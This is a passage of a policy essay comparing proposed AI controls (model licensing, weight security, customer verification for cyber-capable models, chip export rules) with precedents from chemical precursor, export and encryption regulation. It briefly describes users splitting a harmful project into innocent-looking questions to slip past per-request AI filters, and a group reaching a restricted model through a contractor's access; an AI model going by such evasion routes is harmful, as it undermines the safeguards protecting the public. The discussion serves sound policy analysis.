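Most proposals have been for licences to develop models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for developers of advanced general-purpose models. Such a licence would let the regulator set conditions on how developers store their weights, but it would not by itself make it illegal for anyone else to hold a stolen copy.

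Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to licensing from the start. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that licensing would concentrate the industry, and that it would not work because falling costs would let too many people train capable models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, similarly feared that the few organisations with full access to powerful models would gain power over everyone else. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to keep watching for evidence of danger.

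The objection about falling costs is strong against any permanent list of models, but weaker against a licence for only the most capable ones, which few organisations can afford to train at any given time. Regulators would have to remove models from the list as other organisations caught up, and without published criteria they have been slow to remove pathogens from theirs. Howard's worry is harder to answer, because the fixed costs of a secure facility would matter little to OpenAI or Google but could exclude a university, as they seem to have done with some pathogen laboratories.

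### Security duties for weights now in force

Legislators have so far taken the security requirements from these regimes and left out the licence. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. Providers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice commit to planning for attacks by insiders as well as outsiders. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, and the security commitments end when the provider publishes the weights. These exceptions are sensible because protecting a model's weights achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable model.

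California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, but sets no minimum standard. Its reporting rule is also much weaker than those for pathogens and explosives. A laboratory must report a missing vial immediately, and a quarry has 24 hours to report missing explosives, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a reportable critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which may happen months after the theft.

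## Customer checks by sellers of precursor chemicals

Requiring a licence to possess plutonium or plague bacteria is practical because few people need them. But millions of people buy cold medicine, fertiliser and bleach, which a very small number use to make illegal drugs or bombs. Governments therefore require sellers of these "precursor" chemicals to check who is buying, refuse some customers and report suspicious ones. Anthropic and OpenAI now make similar checks before letting customers use the full hacking abilities of their models.

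### Listed chemicals in the United States

The best-studied American controls cover ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two decongestants that criminals use to make methamphetamine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how drug producers got around each new law. Congress first regulated bulk powder, in 1988, and producers switched to tablets. A 1993 act covered ephedrine tablets and required their distributors to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), so producers turned to pseudoephedrine. Acts in 1996 and 2000 limited larger sales of pseudoephedrine but exempted blister packs, and some producers then relied on cold remedies from shops.

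The DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture* (2025), a notice to businesses, sets out the current duties. A wholesaler must see proof of the buyer's identity and keep a record of every regulated sale. If an order is extraordinarily large, or the buyer wants an unusual method of payment or delivery, the wholesaler must tell the local DEA office as soon as it can and send a written report within 15 days. A wholesaler commits a crime if it sells with "reasonable cause to believe" that someone will make drugs from the goods. This standard is much stricter than Justice Kagan's test for accomplices in the Mexico case, under which a supplier has to want the crime to succeed.

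The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 brought shops under federal control. The Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine* explains that the act limits purchases and requires shops to secure their stock and keep a register of buyers. A shop can sell one person at most 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day, and nobody may buy more than 9 grams in 30 days.

### Explosives precursors in Europe

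The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, bars members of the general public from buying, possessing or using certain chemicals above set concentrations. Countries can license individuals to have somewhat stronger versions, but only up to a second limit. The European Union's reason, given in the recitals, is that private citizens have almost no legitimate use for the strongest versions, since weaker solutions or other products do the same job.

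Businesses can still buy restricted chemicals if they need them for their work. Anyone can buy another group of chemicals, but sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious purchases.

Suppose a furniture restorer emails a chemical dealer to order strong hydrogen peroxide for bleaching oak. The dealer can't sell it to a hobbyist, so it asks what business the order is for, the firm's name, address and tax number, proof of identity for the person ordering, and the intended use. The dealer then has to judge whether the answers are consistent. Restorers do bleach wood, but this one has ordered ten times as much as other workshops its size, wants to pay in cash, and is vague about how to use the product. The regulation lists each of these as a warning sign.

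The dealer can refuse the sale. Either way, according to the European Parliament's summary, it must report the order to a national contact point, which operates day and night, within 24 hours of deciding that the order is suspicious. If the order had looked normal, the dealer could have made the sale, kept the details for 18 months, and skipped the full check on similar orders for a year.

The dealer relies on knowing what ordinary customers buy and never learns whether the restorer is telling the truth. A patient criminal who places ordinary-looking orders may therefore go undetected.

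There is little evidence about how many attacks these rules have prevented, because bomb attacks are rare and have many causes. The European Commission (2018) did report that fewer explosives precursors were on public sale after an earlier version of the rules took effect in 2013. Drug controls are easier to study because drug use leaves records in hospitals, prisons and police laboratories.

### The two suppliers of 1995

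In mid-1995 the DEA shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) tracked methamphetamine prices and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests before and after the closures. Much of their data came from California.

| Measure | Change | Time to return to about the old level |
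|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | From 90% to 20% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Down 35% | 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no sign of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

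The closures are the obvious explanation for such large and sudden changes, but they were a single event that affected the whole country, so there is no unaffected state for comparison. Other data are less clear. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins, 2003), a response to an earlier study of the same period, cited a national price series that showed no increase in 1995, although a shortage should reduce drug use by raising the price. But emergency departments recorded 31% fewer cases involving methamphetamine in the year after the closures, and 6% more involving other drugs. The closures probably cut use for a while, though perhaps by less than the California figures suggest. *Parental Substance Use and Foster Care* (Cunningham and Finlay, 2012) estimated that use fell by only 4.1% during two supply shocks in the 1990s, measured by how many users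 sought treatment on their own initiative.

The health policy researcher Harold Pollack thought the market recovered because suppliers had so many ways to get around enforcement (in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*). Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the initial success to "a highly concentrated input supply market" (quoted in *It’s hard to change a market*, on Adam Shostack's blog). They doubted that the same approach would work as well against cocaine or heroin, which have more scattered sources of supply.

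### Cold medicine behind the counter

The limits on shops had a different result. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicine at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had acted with states that had not yet done so. This design is stronger than that of the 1995 study. They found that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Most of the laboratories that disappeared were small, so production fell by only about 25%.

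Methamphetamine consumption did not measurably change. Positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals stayed about the same, as did drug arrests and the price after adjusting for quality. Users were apparently getting the drug from elsewhere, and the DEA reported more imports from Mexico at about that time. Having fewer laboratories still helped, because they produce toxic waste and endanger people nearby. A few states later required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker concluded that this too can reduce the number of small laboratories without much effect on drug use.

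Researchers disagree about how encouraging the overall record of precursor controls is. Giommoni, in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, reviewed twelve studies by one research team and found that the controls were associated with lower drug purity and less demand for hospital care. But of the 37 measures that researchers had evaluated by 2023, only 14 had worked. The others failed because they targeted small operators or chemicals that producers weren't using, or because suppliers found new sources or routes.

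Reuter and Caulkins complained that nobody had weighed the benefits of precursor controls against their drawbacks, which include the burden on sellers and a smaller choice of medicines for patients. They also pointed out that the drawbacks may last while the benefits fade, so a control that is worthwhile in its first year may not be in its tenth.

### Renting computers

SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check anyone renting enough capacity to train a covered model. The California Chamber of Commerce called this intrusive. It objected that operators would have to collect personal data and predict what a customer intended to do, and warned that customers might move to cloud companies outside the United States.

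The privacy complaint is weak, because a customer renting that much computing power is nearly always a company with tens of millions of dollars to spend. The warning about foreign competitors is more serious, and the methamphetamine studies support it. Clusters that can train a frontier model are scarce, so checks on them would resemble the 1995 closures more than the limits on pharmacies. But a customer who is refused loses little if it can rent the same capacity abroad. The checks would also miss companies that train models in their own data centres, because they don't rent the computing power.

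The federal government proposed a similar rule in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2025, before the Commerce Department issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty. The revocation did not affect the identity checks, which were based on a separate order from Trump's first term.

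### Ordering DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and what they order. A careful company compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it asks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a good reason to want the sequence. This is easier than screening peroxide buyers, because most DNA customers never order a sequence that matches.

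In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders has been mostly voluntary. A 2024 federal framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Voluntary screening can miss dangerous orders. In an experiment that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies filled disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A buyer can also divide an order among several companies, as methamphetamine producers did when they sent people from shop to shop for cold medicine. Sales registers do little to stop this unless sellers can see one another's entries.

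### Project Glasswing and its successors

AI developers have gone furthest with customer checks in computer security, where the same ability serves attackers and defenders. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company was adding about 150 organisations and that the first group had found more than 10,000 severe flaws.

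OpenAI admitted more people from the start than Anthropic did. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a programme with several levels, in which customers who passed stricter checks got more powerful tools. In October, Anthropic moved in the same direction by replacing its short list with the three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
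|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | 25 | None |

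OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two levels. OpenAI considers individuals for the lower level only, and forbids customers at both levels from reselling or sharing their access.

These programmes resemble Europe's concentration limits, which restrict the public to weaker solutions but let professionals apply for stronger ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, for vetted customers, and Fable 5.2, for everyone else, are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit risky work, and professionals can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

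Evžen Wybitul gives the main argument for this approach in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). Wybitul accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a request alone doesn't reveal the user's purpose, and concludes that the provider should look for context that is harder to fake than the conversation, such as proof that the user works at a recognised laboratory. An attacker can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. A filter that judges each question separately may pass them all, but under Wybitul's scheme an unverified user could not get any answers on advanced virology. The scheme would leave everyday requests unchecked.

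### Privacy, small firms and false identities

Applicants to Anthropic's programme may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. Anthropic also keeps most participants' data so that it can look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. Security researchers have particular reason to dislike this data retention, because their requests can reveal unfixed flaws in their own systems. Wybitul suggests letting outside companies that already verify identities check applicants. The AI company could then hold less personal information, though it would still store the requests.

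The checks burden small users more than large ones. A small security testing firm that lacks the usual credentials can join the Red Team tier only if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers, and can produce a recent report, contract or client reference. A talented newcomer has none of these, and individuals can't join the tier at all. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which a small charity could hardly do.

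Chemical dealers apply criteria that legislators wrote, whereas AI companies write their own. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion", and a company with this power could favour its business partners. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such security projects, which would help prevent favouritism if the body also decided who gets access.

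False documents are less of a threat to providers of hosted models than to chemical dealers, because a provider can watch what a customer does and cut off access, whereas a dealer fooled by a forged letterhead has already handed over the chemicals. Stolen access is a greater danger. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group had been using Mythos Preview without permission almost since its launch, helped by a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The group had apparently not attacked anyone. Anthropic now requires participants to use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least weekly, with stricter rules from December 15.

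A provider that knows too little about its customers may have to cut off more of them than a rule requires. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June, the company cut off every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026), presumably because it couldn't separate Americans from everyone else. Records of nationality would have let most of them keep their access, but they would have had to give up some privacy.

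### What a few months are worth

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. The methamphetamine market took about as long to recover. If the comparison holds, customer checks at one company would do little more than delay misuse.

A delay is worth more in computer security than it was in the drug market, where users were no better off than before once methamphetamine became pure and cheap again. A flaw that a Glasswing partner has repaired stays repaired, however many attackers later get a strong model. The gain therefore depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws during the delay, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and repairing them has become the slow part. People's vulnerability to a new virus can't be repaired in the same way, so a short delay probably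 achieves less in biology, unless governments use it to stockpile vaccines or improve screening.

Legislators could make the effect of AI providers' checks last longer by copying the duty to report from the chemical rules. A chemical dealer that refuses a suspicious buyer has to tell the authorities, who can then warn other dealers. An AI provider that closes an attacker's account could be required to report it too, which would make it harder for the attacker to open an account with a competitor. The police would also receive some reports about innocent people, as they surely do now about furniture restorers who buy the chemicals for their work.

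Customer checks don't work once a developer publishes a model's weights, because no seller is left to question the buyer. Checks on physical goods still work even then. Screening DNA orders is therefore a better use of resources against biological weapons than checking who uses a particular model, provided that nearly all DNA suppliers take part.

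## Export controls based on end use and end user

The rules for chemical dealers apply to chemicals that legislators have listed. Export controls also began with lists, which covered weapons and dual-use goods such as precise machine tools. Companies could ship most other goods to most countries without permission. Many governments have since added catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items when the exporter knows, or is told, of a forbidden end use or end user. For example, an ordinary electric motor can need a licence because it is going to a missile factory.

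### Iraq's purchases before 1991

In the late 1980s two British steel companies accepted orders for enormous steel tubes, which the buyers described as pipes for a petrochemical plant. The companies asked the trade department whether they needed an export licence, and officials said they did not. The tubes were sections of a giant gun for Iraq. Customs officers seized the last tubes in April 1990, after most had left the country.

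After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought foreign equipment for a secret uranium enrichment programme. One of the programme's methods used huge electromagnets, a technique the United States had used in the Second World War. Other countries had given up the method, and much of the equipment for it was not on any control list.

Governments could hardly license every export of pipes and pumps, so longer control lists could not have solved the problem. The United States already required a licence for unlisted goods that the exporter knew were for nuclear explosives. In December 1990 it announced similar rules for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. A European catch-all control followed in 1995.

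### The American and European rules

The American catch-all controls are in part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. According to BIS's overview, they cover work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, as well as some military users, military intelligence, supercomputers and chip factories. Their breadth varies by country. Exports to a Russian military user need a licence for anything the regulations cover, including ordinary goods, while the rule on Chinese military users applies only to specified items.

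Most of these rules depend on what the exporter knows. The definition of knowledge, which BIS quoted in a 2004 proposal and still uses, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if an exporter consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning more.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by notifying the exporter, regardless of what the exporter knows. A 2001 version of the rules from BXA, as BIS was then called, allows such a notice when there is an "unacceptable risk" that goods will be used in nuclear work or diverted to it. In August 2022 the government used a notice to require Nvidia to get a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, several weeks before BIS published general rules on such chips. A notice applies even to goods already in transit, and the exporter must halt delivery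 until it has a licence.

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals. A committee of officials from several departments can add a party by majority vote if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the party threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Removing a party requires a unanimous vote. Exporters need a licence to send most listed parties anything the regulations cover, so they do not have to judge what the buyer will do with the goods.

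The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 gives officials more of the work. Under article 4, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted dual-use item if the national authority has informed it that the item may be intended for one of three purposes:

- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- military use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU without authorisation.

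An exporter who is aware of such a purpose must tell the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation. Member states can extend this duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion. Article 5 sets similar rules for unlisted surveillance technology that may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The European Commission advised in 2024 that exporters are not "aware" under article 5 just because misuse is possible, but that they must make some effort to find out the intended use.

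### An order for 200 motors

Suppose an American company receives an order for 200 small electric motors from a Moroccan firm that makes packaging machines. In one case, the buyer says the motors will drive conveyor belts and gives its factory's address. In another, the buyer will not say what the motors are for and names a freight forwarder as their final destination.

| Question for the exporter | No warning signs | Two warning signs |
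|---|---|---|
| Is the motor on the control list? | No | No |
| Is the destination under embargo? | No | No |
| Is anyone involved on the Entity List or a similar list? | No | Not under the names given |
| Has BIS sent a notice? | No | No |
| Does the exporter know of a forbidden use? | No, and it can rely on the buyer's word | It must ask before it can answer |
| What can it do? | Ship without a licence | Ship only if the answers explain the warning signs |

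BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains the last two steps. An exporter that sees no "red flags" generally has no duty to check what the customer tells it, but it must make enquiries if it sees one, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Both of the odd facts about the Moroccan buyer are also on BIS's list of red flags, so its exporter has to ask about them.

The buyer might explain that the forwarder combines deliveries for a factory outside Casablanca, and send drawings of the conveyor. If the exporter can confirm this, it can ship. If the buyer remains vague, the exporter should either drop the sale or give BIS the facts, normally in a licence application, and wait. If the exporter ships anyway and the motors go to a missile plant, BIS can argue that the exporter knew.

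The company also can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to discuss what customers want the motors for. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty. An exporter in the EU would face a less demanding test unless its country's law covers suspicion, because two unexplained oddities may not amount to awareness.

### A supplier's duty that depends on the use

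Catch-all controls are partly upstream and partly downstream. The duty falls on the supplier before anyone is hurt, but only a particular use or user triggers it. The motor company has to respond to what it learns about a particular buyer, but it does not have to imagine everything its customers might do or make its motors any differently.

Catch-all controls go further than negligent entrustment, which lets victims sue after the harm. Under a catch-all control, knowingly sending a non-defective motor to a missile programme without a licence is an offence even if nobody fires a missile. So even if regulators look at applications, as Ng argues they should, motor makers still have some responsibility for the applications they know about.

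Ng could accept a catch-all control for AI with little change to his position. It would apply to a developer that knowingly helped a weapons programme, but SB 1047 was mainly about attackers the developer had never heard of. A catch-all control does nothing about those attackers until a warning sign appears or the government sends a notice.

### Enforcement and diversion

The American chip-design company Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay about $140 million. It had sold design tools to a Chinese military university under an alias for the university, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. Soon after the listing, Cadence's head of sales in China had told colleagues to use the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Prosecutors seldom have such clear evidence that a company knew who its customer was.

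Companies are also responsible for what individual employees know. An employee of Amplifier Research, a Pennsylvania company, went to prison for 42 months for concealing unlicensed exports. BIS also charged the company with acting with knowledge, and the company received a suspended fine of $500,000. Export Law Blog criticised the knowledge charge. BIS does at least warn companies in its guidance that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to them, which gives them a reason to pass red flags up to senior staff.

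The largest cases mostly involve listed buyers or listed goods. A company can face a civil penalty for supplying a party on the Entity List even if it did not know who the buyer was. Proving what a company knew about the use of an unlisted part is much harder, so the number of cases involving unlisted parts is a poor measure of how many forbidden sales take place.

Intermediaries make knowledge even harder to establish. In 2003 Asher Karni, a businessman in South Africa, ordered 200 triggered spark gaps from an American manufacturer through a firm in New Jersey. Hospitals use these electrical switches in machines that break up kidney stones, but the switches can also detonate nuclear weapons. Karni said they were for a hospital in Soweto. A hospital would have needed only a few, so the size of the order was a warning sign. But the case depended on a tip, which led American agents to have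 the manufacturer disable the first batch and to follow it to Pakistan.

Diversion on a national scale is harder to stop. In January 2024, researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics and their colleagues estimated that the value of Russia's imports of goods critical to its weapons production was only about 10% lower than before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Much of the supply came through third countries. Russia was also paying higher prices, so the quantity probably fell by more than 10%. These were listed goods under close international scrutiny, so controls on unlisted goods are unlikely to do better.

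### Companies half-owned by listed ones

A company on the Entity List can also buy through a subsidiary that isn't on it. In September 2025 BIS extended the controls to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties, counting indirect and combined stakes, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. Under this rule, if one listed company owned 30% of a trading firm and another owned 25%, the firm would face the same controls as its owners. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but couldn't determine the owner's share would need a licence, unless an exception applied.

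Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. Kharon, a company that sells information on sanctions risks, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had linked the extension to talks on a broader deal. China extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

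The National Law Review notes that, for now, the Entity List generally covers only the parties it names. An exporter must still investigate if it has reason to think that an unlisted subsidiary will pass the goods to its listed parent. The episode shows that a test based on ownership, which is much clearer than one based on purpose, can close a gap in the law. It also shows how easily a security rule can become something governments trade in negotiations.

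### Computing power for weapons, then for anything

BIS applied the catch-all controls to AI training in May 2025. Under its policy statement (BIS 2025), an exporter may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud company if the exporter knows both that the company will use them to train a model for a customer headquartered in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo, and that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same conditions apply when a cloud company that already has the chips changes how it uses them, and when Americans provide support or services for the training.

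BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the same day, lists warning signs for chip sellers. A buyer may have ordered no advanced chips before the first controls in October 2022, or may want hundreds delivered to a home address. A data centre may lack the power and cooling to run what it has ordered. Another warning sign is a cloud company that can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. This nearly reverses the rule in the motor example, because the seller must now ask questions when a customer doesn't know enough about its own customers.

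Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* suggested that the policy might let BIS attribute knowledge to cloud companies because it had put them on notice of what Chinese customers might be doing. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement* similarly predicted that BIS would rely more on the "high probability" part of the definition of knowledge.

The second condition is especially hard to apply to general-purpose models. Suppose a Chinese video company rents chips in Malaysia to train a language model for writing captions. An army could later use the same model to analyse intercepted messages, even if nobody involved in training it had weapons in mind. The chip seller can't know about this later use if the customer hasn't thought of it yet.

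BIS has since moved towards tests that are easier to check. In May 2026 it confirmed that it already required licences for advanced chips going to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered entities worldwide*, 2026). A January rule on selling some advanced chips to China requires the recipient to screen its customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

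The rule that goes furthest took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop customers from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in other countries. The rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other embargoed places (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The requirement would not depend on what those companies use the computing power for.

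"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That is less than a hundredth of the capacity of a cluster that SB 1047 would have covered. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. Centres already above it have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

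The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many sales to American-owned companies are exempt. BIS cited the risk of diversion. For those countries, it has largely stopped relying on exporters to notice suspicious buyers and will examine the sales itself. This suggests it did not think the red flags were working well enough.

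### What a provider can know about a remote user

A cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents, how they are connected and how long they run. Hundreds of closely linked chips running for weeks are probably training a model, but the cloud company can't tell from this what the model is for, and the customer may encrypt its data. If a rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, the cloud company can usually find this out from company registers, payment details and contracts.

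A chip seller that checks its customers can still be wrong about who they are. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, faces allegations that it routed large quantities of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press article *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Singapore began an investigation in February 2025 and found insufficient evidence that the company's then chief executive had committed a crime. If a government with powers to question people can't settle such a case quickly, a chip seller working from forms and certificates often won't be able to either.

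The provider of a hosted model can judge a customer's purpose better than a cloud company can, because it can read the customer's requests. If a customer says it runs a language school but asks for help with missile guidance, the request doesn't fit its stated business, just as an order for lasers doesn't fit a bakery. Legislators could require a provider that sees such a mismatch to ask for an explanation, and to stop the work or report it if the answer is unconvincing.

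Kagan's test for accomplices gives providers an incentive not to look for misuse, which a ban on self-blinding would also weaken. A provider that switched off its monitoring to avoid learning about weapons work would violate the ban. But the ban only covers information that reaches a company in the normal course of business, so it might not apply to a provider that had never monitored its customers.

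### No customer to ask

Like a chemical dealer's checks, end-use and end-user controls don't work for a public download, because there is no buyer to question. The developer of an open-weight model can be almost certain that somebody in an embargoed country will download it, but the red flags in these rules concern what an exporter knows about a particular buyer.

American export law mostly doesn't cover such downloads. BIS (2024) notes in its guidance for banks that the regulations do not apply to certain published information and software. BIS's brief attempt to control model weights also excluded published weights, and the November rule repealed it.

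Export controls can still apply to a developer that deals directly with a particular user. Under the May 2025 policy, an American may need a licence to help train a model that they know is for Chinese military intelligence. An American company would probably not need a licence to post its weights publicly, but it could need one to help a Chinese military intelligence unit fine-tune them.

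## Cryptography: why export controls were relaxed

In the 1990s the American government tried to use export law to control published software that could encrypt messages, and it gave up most of that control in January 2000. Many supporters of open-weight AI models conclude from this that controls on published information fail, and do harm while they are in force.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only someone with the right key can read. The key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many.

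Until the 1970s hardly anyone but soldiers, diplomats and spies used strong encryption, and the United States classed it as a munition. As Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the State Department licensed munitions sale by sale, required the exporter to name the final customer, and could refuse a license even if the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere. But the Commerce Department, which licensed dual-use goods, considered foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a controlled item from suppliers outside the controlling state's reach.

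Americans could legally use any encryption at home, but export controls limited what they could buy. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version of a product for the home market was expensive, and it showed foreign customers that they were getting a weaker one. The law professor Michael Froomkin wrote in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that export controls probably slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States.

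### Forty bits, PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed to quick export approval for certain encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could find such a key in about a month. Even encryption this weak would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to identify a message as worth recording.

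Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, had already cast doubt on the 40-bit limit. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with much longer keys, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for illegal export but dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that the decision was influenced by a book of PGP's source code, which MIT Press had printed in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book. A foreigner could therefore buy it and scan in the program, while an American who posted the same code online risked prosecution.

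The government also tried to make strong encryption that it could read. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys. Two federal agencies would each hold part of a copy of every chip's key, for use in authorised wiretaps. The government adopted the design as a voluntary standard, but few people bought the chips. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption.

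### What the courts held in Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code, the accompanying paper or even instructions in English. He sued in 1995, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

The majority held that source code, the text that programmers write and read, is expression when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that speakers must get official permission before publishing. American courts sometimes accept prior restraints, but only with strict safeguards, and this one had almost none. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had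 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. Immediate danger to the country can justify a prior restraint in very rare cases, but the judges noted that the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause such danger.

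The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The case went back to the trial court, where Bernstein lost in 2003 for lack of standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. According to an article in Lawfare, the withdrawn opinion has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

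Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version if it contained controlled software. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it did not strike down the controls, and the judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech. They said the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way", and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new rules.

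No appeals court ruling still in force, then, holds that the encryption controls were unconstitutional.

### From the State Department to the rules of 2000

In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended allowing easy export of products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's 56-bit cipher.

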